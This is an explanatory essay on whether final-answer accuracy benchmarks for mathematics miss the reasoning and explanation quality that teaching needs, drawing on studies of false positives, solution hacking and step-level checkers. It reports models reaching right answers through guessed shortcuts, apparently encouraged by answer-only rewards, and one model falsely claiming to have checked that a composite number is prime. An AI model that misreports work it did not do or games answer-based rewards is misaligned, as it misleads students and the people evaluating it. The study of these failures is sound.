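# Do accuracy benchmarks miss the quality of reasoning and explanation that education needs?

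## What final-answer scoring measures and what teaching needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best-known mathematics benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots, consist of school and competition problems. Researchers usually score only the final answer and report final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's last stated answer matches the reference answer. Developers have long quoted these figures when they release a model. But teachers and students use models for much more than answers. They read the worked steps, ask for hints, and hand over homework for marking. Evidence on how far accuracy can guide these uses ranges from checks of single steps to trials with students.

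### How an accuracy benchmark works

The evaluator gives the model a problem and lets it write a solution. A short program finds the final answer in that text, a second routine decides whether it is equivalent to the reference answer, and the evaluator averages the verdicts. For $N$ problems, with $a_i$ the reference answer to problem $i$ and $\hat a_i$ the answer that the program extracts,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i \equiv a_i],$$

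where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. The written solution, meaning the steps that the model shows the reader, does not appear in the formula.

Two datasets from 2021 made this practice standard. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Both datasets include full worked solutions, but their headline scores depend only on the final answer.

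Finding a model's final answer and deciding whether it matches the correct one both take some care. MATH puts each answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, so a program can find it. The rules of Hendrycks and colleagues treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignore spaces, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which tested the Minerva models, used algebra software to compare answers and counted a solution as correct "independent of the quality of the chain-of-thought preceding it" (the worked steps). *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a cruder rule for GSM8K, which takes the last number in the text and requires an exact match. Under that rule, a response ending with "14 eggs, packed in 2 boxes" is graded on the 2, even if the question asked for the number of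 eggs.

Some scores are even less informative about the text a student would read, because they combine many solutions. In part of the Minerva evaluation, the researchers sampled up to 256 solutions to each problem and scored only the most common answer.

### The case for checking only the answer

Final-answer scoring takes few resources, and anyone with the same outputs and the same program will get the same score. Before MATH, the alternatives were formal proof systems, which require problems to be written in a special language, or measures of word overlap with a reference text, which are weak evidence of whether the mathematics is right.

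Checking only the final answer can also be more reliable than judging the whole response. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark one model's responses to 305 university-level problems as correct or incorrect, then compared their verdicts with those of a language model acting as judge. When the judge extracted the values of named variables and compared only those with the reference, it agreed with the experts 98% of the time. When it compared the whole response with the whole reference solution, agreement fell to about 90%, and it wrongly accepted about 20 responses, up from one or two with the narrower check. Fluent derivations that end in a wrong value seem to mislead model judges.

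Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a results page for a 500-problem sample of MATH, includes an error that final-answer scoring catches but someone skimming the tidy algebra could easily miss. The task is to simplify 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrites the sum as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80° and computes the three squares as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but adds them to get 8 instead of 9, so it answers 11 instead of 12. The only feedback from the scoring is the word "incorrect", while a teacher would credit the identity and circle the addition.

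Chance is a fairly small problem for final-answer scoring. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-question contest for strong high-school students, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a blind guess rarely succeeds. A model that scores well across many such problems must be doing something right most of the time. Final-answer scoring was therefore enough to track the progress of weak models. The first models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and lucky reasoning could not plausibly explain the gap between those scores and 90%.

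### When the leading models all score near the top

That progress has now brought scores close to the maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters, its adjustable numbers, to reach 40% on MATH, and called this impractical. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K just over two years after the dataset's release, and that OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% on MATH in 2024.

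By January 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's MATH 500 table scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, a difference of two problems in 500 between first and third. In April 2026, the leader on Vals AI's *AIME* table scored 98.13%, on an exam where the median human contestant solves four to six problems out of fifteen. The company has archived both tests and no longer runs them on new models. In June, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the 2026 AIME and the previous leader at 99.17%, a gap of one answer in 120. The same model scored 96.67% on a Kangaroo contest for grades 7 and 8. Newer models often have no published score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it notes that cost or positioning could also explain an omission.

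The term for this is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a saturated benchmark as one on which the top models come close to the highest score observed and their scores are no longer statistically distinguishable. Their test compares the gap between two scores $s_1$ and $s_k$ with its standard error,

$$SE_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n} + \frac{s_k(1-s_k)}{n}},$$

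and treats the models as alike if the gap is smaller than about twice that error. Applied to the MATH 500 table with $n = 500$, the test fails to separate the leader from any of the next fifteen models, down to GPT 5 Nano at 93.8%, which costs a twenty-fifth as much to run per word as GPT 5. (Akhtar and colleagues use a smaller effective $n$, which would group even more models together.) They rate 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined as highly saturated.

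Saturation isn't necessarily a fault. Akhtar and colleagues point out that it may simply mean models have mastered the task, and for producing answers to school mathematics this is close to the truth. However, not quite all of the remaining errors come from bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 GSM8K problems, discarded 26 as ambiguous or contradictory, and corrected the reference answer to one more. Across the fifteen benchmarks they cleaned this way, the models of early 2025 still made real mistakes on simple tasks. Those models are old now, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026, though it is something of a trick question that people get wrong too.

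The usual response to saturation is to find harder problems. The best model of early 2026 scored about 60% on the university coursework used by Gao and colleagues. MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics, now lists its competition benchmarks as deprecated and concentrates on research-level tasks (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Harder problems make it possible to rank models again, but they do little for a teacher of fractions, whose problems have not become harder. If two models both answer every question in a grade 7 textbook correctly, the teacher's choice between them depends on what they write in reaching the answer. One of several solutions Epoch AI proposes is to stop requiring that outputs be easy to grade, and that seems to be the right requirement to drop for education.

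Some evidence suggests that the discarded text holds usable information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a model judge to compare pairs of transcripts from correctly solved problems only, where accuracy cannot separate the models. These comparisons predicted performance on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only scores. In mathematics, however, the method failed to beat the baseline in three of the five half-year periods tested. The method also predicted problem-solving strength rather than how clearly a model would explain a solution to a twelve-year-old.

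### A right answer from a wrong rule

Suppose a pupil asks for help simplifying 16/64, and the written solution cancels the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom to get 1/4. That answer is correct. Using the same method, the pupil then cancels the 2s in 12/24 and gets 1/4 again, but the correct answer is 1/2.

The rule turns $(10a+b)/(10b+c)$ into $a/c$, and the two are equal only when $c(9a+b) = 10ab$. Of the 360 fractions below 1 that have this form and no zero digits, the rule works for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

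A reasonably large test set would expose a model that consistently used this rule, because the rule fails on nearly every other fraction. But a pupil reads one solution at a time, and a model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the solution on the page is sound. A model can do harm by using a bad rule just once. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such a solution is a false positive, because answer checking passes it despite the flaw. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) identify school mathematics as a setting where such faulty steps could mislead students.

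### Four properties of a written solution

The example shows the difference between a correct answer and sound reasoning, in which each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the steps together establish the answer. Either can occur without the other. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate axes with four possible outcomes. In one of these, the reverse of the 16/64 case, a valid derivation is followed by a copying or rounding error in the last line, and an answer check gives the solution zero.

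Faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, is a separate matter. A model may have met 16/64 = 1/4 so often in training that it recalls the answer, then writes out a sound textbook derivation that had no part in producing it. Shukla and colleagues propose a score, for which they have not yet reported results, that measures whether the written steps support the answer. They make no claim about the model's internal computation.

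The remaining property is usefulness to a particular learner. Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 is the shortest sound solution. A pupil who does not see that 16 goes into 64 may do better with repeated halving, through 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8. A pupil who already believes in cancelling digits needs to see the rule fail on 12/24, which neither derivation shows. Measures of reasoning quality do not show which of these explanations to prefer. Xia and colleagues score solutions for redundancy as well as validity, and *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) argues that step checkers are often too generous to steps that are correct but unneeded. The three extra halvings are inefficient, but some pupils need them to understand the solution.

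### What each educational use requires

An answer key needs only correct answers, so final-answer accuracy is the right measure for it. The last few percentage points still matter, because at 96% accuracy a 25-question key contains one error on average.

A worked solution also needs sound steps that are small enough for its readers to follow. Faithfulness to how the model reached its answer hardly matters, because the student wants a way to solve the problem. Gao and colleagues complain that the explanations supplied with many exam questions justify the answer without showing how to find it. Such an explanation can be correct and sound but still leave a student unable to solve the next problem.

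When marking, a model has to judge a student's solution instead of producing its own. Being able to solve the problem helps, but the model must also follow an unfamiliar method, find the first wrong step and give credit for what came before it. Faithfulness does matter here, because if the written reasons did not determine the mark, a student who appeals will be disputing the wrong reasons.

Final-answer accuracy can't measure the quality of a hint, because a good hint usually contains no final answer to extract. A hint that does contain one has failed, a fault researchers call answer leakage. A good hint gives one sound step or question that fits the point where the student is stuck. Tutoring dialogue requires this at every turn as the student's understanding changes, and the tutor also needs a correct solution that it doesn't reveal. If the student asks how the tutor arrived at something,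 the explanation must also be faithful to the reasoning the tutor actually used.

### Three claims to keep apart

Critics of accuracy benchmarks tend to combine several complaints that require different evidence. One is that correct answers hide unsound reasoning. Testing this claim requires reading solutions with correct final answers and measuring how often their reasoning is unsound. That rate may well depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems. If it were close to zero for current models on school mathematics, accuracy would be a decent proxy for sound reasoning in that subject.

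Another claim is that sound reasoning can still be a poor explanation. Settling this claim requires criteria for good explanation, which have to come from research on teaching, and raters who can apply them consistently. Checking proofs can't settle it.

The last claim is that a highly rated explanation may not produce learning. Raters judge the text, but learning has to be measured by whether students improve on later problems they solve without help. Stronger models could resolve the complaint about unsound reasoning within a few years without resolving the other two.

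## How often correct answers rest on unsound reasoning

Researchers have checked the reasoning behind models' correct answers to several sets of hard problems, and they rejected it in anywhere from about 8% to more than 90% of cases. The rate depends on the problems, the age of the models and how strict the graders were.

### Olympiad problems and the models of early 2025

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose developers had trained them with rewards for correct final answers. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 problems with a definite answer: 59 from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 31 from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 56 from an online collection of high-school olympiad problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the solutions alongside the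 official ones in three rounds, with a different reader each time. They rejected the reasoning if any step was unsound.

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but the readers found sound reasoning in only 39.7%. That makes 59 false positives among 117 correct answers, or about half. Thirteen of the correct answers were to IMO problems, and none of those thirteen had a sound derivation. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions in the online collection. According to its results table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers there with sound reasoning.)

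One of the flawed solutions concerns the polynomial $x^5 - 10x^3 + ax^2 + bx + c$. The task is to find how large the largest root $m$ can be if all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots are equal, which leads to $m = 4$. That is the right answer, but the solution never rules out a larger $m$ with four unequal roots. A proof could use the fact that the other four roots add up to $-m$ and their squares add up to $20 - m^2$. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so $m^2 \le 4(20 - m^2)$, which gives $m \le 4$. This kind of guessing was the main fault in 34.1% of the flawed solutions, and broader logical errors were the main fault in 59.8%.

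One geometry solution reaches the correct answer, 3, through reasoning that would confuse any pupil who tried to follow it. The problem is about a triangle ABC in which the line AD bisects the angle at A. The model reduces the required expression to $5(x-3)/(x-5)$, where $x$ is the length of AC, and then states that this equals 3, although it equals 7 when $x = 10$. The readers blamed that last step, but the first mistake comes earlier, where the model places C on the bisector, which is impossible in a triangle.

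Some of the other solutions that the readers rejected would do a pupil little harm. In one problem, an intelligence station picks each week's password at random from the three it did not use the week before. The task is to find the chance that password A, used in week 1, is used again in week 7. The model writes the correct rule, $P_{n+1} = \frac{1}{3}(1 - P_n)$, and applies it six times to get 61/243, which proves the answer. It then adds a check using a general formula, but makes two sign errors that cancel out. A teacher would cross out the check and give nearly full marks. Guo and colleagues count the whole solution as flawed under their rule, so their figure of one half is somewhat higher than a teacher's would be.

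Newer models have also long overtaken DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On one task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 got every step right in 94% of its proofs, while GPT-4.1 did so in 7% and GPT-4o in almost none. GPT-5.4 gives complete proofs for about 49% of the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), which now covers newer models. The MathOlympiadEval result shows that a model can score high on accuracy while reasoning very poorly, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens with the models students use now.

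### Correct constants without proofs

Inequalities are an especially good place to look for false positives, because finding the answer is often much easier than proving it. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had IMO-level medallists write 200 new problems for the IneqMath benchmark. Each answer is either the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions, so a program can check it.

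A simple example is the problem of finding the largest $C$ for which $a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives $2 \ge C$, so $C$ cannot be more than 2. A model that stops there and answers 2 will get full credit from an answer check, even though it has tested only one pair of numbers and hasn't shown that the inequality holds with $C = 2$ for all the others. To show that, it needs the fact that $(\sqrt a - \sqrt b)^2$ is never negative.

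Sheng and colleagues had five model judges check each solution. One checked the answer, and the others looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, rounded numbers in place of exact ones, and arithmetic errors. When a solution had to pass all five checks, Grok 3 mini's score fell from 71.5% on answers alone to 6.0%, and o1's fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. The best of the 29 models, o3, reached 21.0%, or about 31% when the researchers let it write longer solutions. On average, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap and 59.7% drew conclusions from a few examples, but only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. Most of these solutions therefore get the arithmetic right but leave out why the answer is correct, which is often what a student wanted to learn.

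The 6% and 8% are best treated as extremes, for three reasons. First, the relation problems offer six options, so a blind guess is right one time in six, compared with one time in a thousand on the AIME. Second, the judges make mistakes, and a solution must pass five of them, so a mistake by any one can wrongly fail it. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, against 91% to 96% for the three other judges of steps. Third, the limit on length hurt some models badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.0% in the main test, where it rarely gave a correct answer, but 43% on a 40-problem subset in a later experiment.

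### Sampling more solutions

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether generating many solutions and keeping the best would get rid of false positives. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from open Llama and Qwen models and had a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) pick one. People then read the chosen solution step by step. Unlike the readers of MathOlympiadEval, they could ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer.

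More sampling raised accuracy on both the answer check and the human reading, but the gap between the two remained at every sample size. False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in general-purpose models than in models built for mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false-positive rate than a general one with 70 billion.

The flawed reasoning is much easier to spot in one of the paper's examples than in another. In the first, a Llama model answers an AIME problem under seven headings such as "Simplify the formula". Under each heading it describes what the step would involve but calculates nothing, and then it gives the correct answer, 245, which it may well have recalled from training. In the second, a Qwen model needs the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$. It gives the sum as 3.31758, when the true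 value is about 3.847. Both numbers start with 3, so the final answer is still correct, and a student would have to redo the sum to find the error.

Wang and colleagues found that false positives inflate one common measure more than the rest. The measure is pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ attempts ends in the right answer. This isn't surprising, since a program that picked a random integer from 0 to 999 for every AIME problem would have a pass@256 of

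$$1 - \left(\tfrac{999}{1000}\right)^{256} \approx 23\%.$$

A student who asks for help gets one reply, so such scores are a poor guide to what the student will read. However, the models in this study are old, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works at length before answering.

### Shortcuts in newer models

The best evidence on recent models comes from Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They study what they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that experts would not accept. It need not match the reference solution, because any method that experts regard as legitimate is fine. To decide a case, they put three questions to the suspect step:

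- Does the shortcut replace the step that the problem is meant to test, or only something incidental?
- Does it avoid the skill in question, or exercise that skill in another way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They sort the shortcuts into numerical search, running through candidates, extending a pattern from a few cases, guessing a formula, and guessing the answer. A residual group includes solutions that drop a condition without mention and solve an easier problem. The mix depends on the subject. About two-thirds of the shortcuts in physics are guessed formulas, and 60% of those in chemistry are guessed answers.

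In one chemistry problem, the model's hack is close to a proper solution. The task is to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalls thallium sulfate, calculates that it is 81% thallium, and stops. It never calculates the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Two more lines of arithmetic would have made the solution a reasonable argument. The model is sometimes explicit about using a hack. One solution includes the sentence "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposes a candidate.

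Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They then had a panel of three models vote on whether each solution was a hack. From the votes they compute a derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA), which gives credit only for correct answers without a hack. If $C_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct, $H_i$ is 1 when solution $i$ is a hack, and $h$ is the share of correct answers that are hacks, then

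$$\text{DAA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i(1 - H_i) = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - h).$$

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and 21.0% of its correct answers were hacks. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 0.481 × 0.790, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hacks among correct answers (%) | DAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
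| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of the eleven models, but the adjustment moves it to third on DAA, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's DAA is probably slightly too high, because Gemini is one of the three judges and no model may judge its own work. A Gemini solution therefore counted as a hack only if both remaining judges agreed, while for most other models two votes out of three were enough.

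Hacks become much more common as problems get harder. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. These percentages include wrong answers as well as right ones. They also overstate the increase, because only the strongest models attempted the textbook problems. Counting only the strongest version of each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

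Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate of hacks. PHYBench, a physics set whose answers are formulas, is among the hardest in the study but has the lowest rate, at 16%. The rate is 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they don't claim to have shown this is the cause.

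Newer versions of a model usually take fewer shortcuts. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8, which was also less accurate. A different judge scored each family, so the rates can be compared within a family but not between families.

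Ren and colleagues think training explains why models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. If a developer rewards only the final answer, a model gets more reward from guessing and checking than from giving up, and a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a proof. That is plausible, but they haven't run the training experiment that would test it.

### When a shortcut still proves the answer

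The panel's verdicts are far from perfect. Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and the panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. But a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed about 65% of the time, because the experts called that share of the solutions clean.

The panel found 63 of the 103 hacks that the experts confirmed, or 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. The researchers describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged clean solutions, though only by eight. A separate correction for how they chose the sample also raises the rate in mathematics for the three strongest models, from 31% to about 37%.

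A deeper problem is that what the paper calls a "hack" includes at least one valid proof. Its main example in mathematics asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers to see which are prime, and multiplies runs of six until one gives the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this shows only that the candidate matches the product. But that is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so no other set of primes could give the same product. The remaining objection is that the model did not use the number theory that the problem was supposed to test.

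Solution hacking therefore includes two different faults. The solution in the thallium example doesn't establish its answer, while the one in the primes example does, but by an unwanted method. The published rates don't separate the two faults. Judging by the types of shortcut, though, most of the hacks in mathematics are probably real gaps in the argument. Guessed formulas and guessed answers make up 69% of these hacks, while numerical search and running through candidates, the shortcuts most likely to end in a proof, make up about 16%.

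A teacher sets a problem to practise a method, so a teacher cares how the model found the answer, while someone who just needs the six primes has no reason to. Take $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Trying 1, 2 and 3 shows that 2 and 3 are solutions, and since a quadratic has at most two, this is a complete proof. Although this solution is sound, the pupil can't use its method on the next exercise, $x^2 - 5x + 5 = 0$, which has no whole-number solutions. In an earlier lesson, on what it means for a number to solve an equation, trying values might be the right method. Whether a method is a shortcut therefore depends on the lesson, and someone has to tell the model what the lesson is.

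Telling models not to take shortcuts does help. Ren and colleagues gave three models 336 hard problems with and without such an instruction. They tested four versions of it, all of which let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest also made the model name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. With this version, hacks fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while DAA fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The model gave up in 22.5% of cases. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the instruction also led the models to give up on some problems that they could have solved properly.

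A gentler version seems better suited to teaching. It stated that credit depended on the method and allowed a systematic search where that was the intended approach. Hacks fell to 12.6%, accuracy slipped only to 39.8%, and DAA rose slightly, to 35.1%. On contest mathematics, a third version, which required a proof that the answer was the only possible one, raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%. At least some of the time, the models could give a proper derivation but did so only when asked. An honest "I can't solve this rigorously" is also more useful to a student than a guess that looks like a derivation.

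### Whether the steps shown are the steps taken

Even a sound solution may not reflect how the model found its answer. Reasoning models write a long working text, or trace, before the solution, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in such traces feed into later ones. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% went unused, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model is confident of its answer too early, its written reasoning has more serious gaps, with 0.43 per solution against 0.14 on common-sense questions. The difference was smaller on graduate-level science, at 2.14 against 1.90. *RFEval* (2026) checks for "silent correction", where the text drops an earlier error without mentioning it. These problems usually don't harm a learner if the solution on the page is sound.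 A silent correction is worse, because a pupil who has copied down the wrong line has no prompt to go back and fix it. The clearest harm comes when a solution reports work the model didn't do. In one case from Ren and colleagues, the model claims to have checked exhaustively that a number is prime when it equals 23² × 1867. The expert found this by doing the arithmetic, but the model judging the solution accepted the claim, as a pupil probably would.

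### Problems at school level

Nearly all of these rates come from olympiad problems or harder, but most tutoring covers much easier material. The textbook problems in Ren and colleagues are the closest match to that material. The mathematics problems in that set came from college textbooks and the two easiest levels of MATH. The models got 99.5% of the answers right, and the panel flagged one solution in 200. The panel can't have raised many false alarms on these problems, because if it had wrongly flagged sound solutions as often as it did on the hard problems, it would have flagged about one in six.

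The claim that correct answers hide unsound reasoning is therefore weakest in school mathematics, where it would affect most pupils. If each pupil in a class of 30 read 20 worked solutions a week, a rate of 0.5% would mean three unsound solutions a week across the whole class. Those three matter, but pupils also meet errors in textbooks and make plenty of their own. For a strong model on school mathematics, final-answer accuracy looks like a decent proxy for sound reasoning.

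In easy chemistry, the rate of hacks was 3.9%, but 22.5% of the answers were wrong, so the ordinary answer check catches the bigger problem.

The 0.5% figure has limits. The panel was checking for shortcuts and might miss an error like the cube-root sum, where a wrong number leads to the right answer by chance. Only the strongest models were tested on the easy problems, and a school may well use a smaller, cheaper one. None of these studies included a human review of a large sample of current models' solutions to, for example, grade 7 problems. That review, or a count of the errors in a deployed tutor's replies, would answer the question better than any panel of models.

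Students who train for olympiads or take university courses early, however, face problems like the hard ones in Ren and colleagues, where between 11% and 24% of the correct answers from the five models released in 2026 were hacks. On problems this difficult, many of these students could not tell a guessed formula from a known theorem, and checking the final answer against the answer key would give them false reassurance.

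## Checking a solution step by step

Three rounds of reading by mathematics graduates would be far too slow for a school that wants to check every worked solution a model gives its pupils. Researchers have tried to automate the checking with step-level grading, which judges each step of a solution separately or finds the first wrong step. The checker is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes.

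### How a checker goes through a solution

Suppose a model has to solve $3(x-2) = 2x + 5$ and writes three lines:

1. $3x - 2 = 2x + 5$
2. $x - 2 = 5$
3. $x = 7$

The first line is wrong, because the 3 should multiply the 2 as well. The other two lines follow correctly from it. (The right answer is 11.)

ParaStepVerifier, which Guo and colleagues built alongside MathOlympiadEval, works like most checkers. A program splits the solution into steps and joins any step shorter than 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to its neighbour. A language model then receives the problem, the earlier steps, the step to judge, and the later steps for context. It assumes the earlier steps are correct and decides whether the step follows from them and the problem. Its instructions are to look for guessing, circular reasoning, misuse of inequalities and other logical errors. They leave out calculation errors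 because ordinary software can often catch those.

If $V$ is 1 for a step that passes and 0 for one that fails, the verdict on a solution $S$ with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to a problem $P$ is

$$\text{Correct}(S \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i \mid P, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

A solution is therefore correct only if every step is correct. A checker that detected the error in the equation above would score the solution 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

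This rule makes even a small error rate in the checker expensive. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, and that these errors are independent. It will then wrongly reject a sound 30-step solution with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

To bring that down to 5%, the checker could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 600. But the errors are probably not independent. A checker that misreads some piece of notation may misread it on every line, so its false alarms affect fewer solutions than if they were independent. The solutions in MathOlympiadEval are also short, with five steps on average and at most 13. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would reject only about 5% of sound five-step solutions.

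False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is. If it misses the error in a flawed solution but mistakenly rejects a correct line, it still correctly marks the whole solution as wrong. A student who relied on that checker would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

Guo and colleagues measured their checkers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected solutions that were flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that the checker rejected). They tested the list of faults and the step-by-step judging separately and together.

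| Checker | Whole solution, no list (F1, %) | Whole solution, with list | Step by step, no list | Step by step, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

For three of the four checkers, the list of faults helped more than splitting the solution into steps. Once Gemini 2.0 Flash had the list, splitting added only 0.6 points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from telling the checker what to look for, which can be done without splitting the solution. Still, with both changes, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched a single reading by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro at about a tenth of the cost.

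These scores also look better than they are. On the 146 problems with a definite answer, 60% of the solutions were flawed, so a checker that rejected every solution would have an F1 of about 75%.

### What different checkers report

Some checkers label every step. PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, made this possible on a large scale. It contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to MATH problems. Each label is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (incorrect). Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score steps automatically.

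Human labels are expensive, but automatic labels have worked less well. Xia and colleagues trained a small model on PRM800K, which has human labels, and compared it with a process reward model of the same size that other researchers had trained on Math-Shepherd, an automatically labeled dataset about six times as large. The model trained on human labels ranked a flawed solution below a sound one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other model and 50% for guessing. More recently, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported that a model trained on automatic labels scored very low at locating errors.

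If every step needs a label, it is unclear how to label the steps after a mistake. Lines 2 and 3 of the equation follow validly from a false line, so people could reasonably label them correct or incorrect. *ProcessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by having the checker find only the first wrong step. The checker outputs an index $i \in \{-1, 0, \dots, n-1\}$, where $-1$ means that every step is correct. Steps are numbered from 0, so the right output for the equation is 0. A step can be wrong because it states something false or omits a condition or justification that the argument needs.

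The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which people marked the first error. Its score is also called F1 but is defined differently:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}},$$

where $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the right step, and $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that rejects everything scores zero.

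The early results are now mostly of historical interest. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the best open model of the time was about as good as GPT-4o at finding errors, and process reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small models, three of them recent, on a similar benchmark, PRMBench. The models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly but found the first error only 58% to 66% of the time. Giving them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Larger models presumably do better, but a checker that points to the wrong line a third of the time would be of little use to a student.

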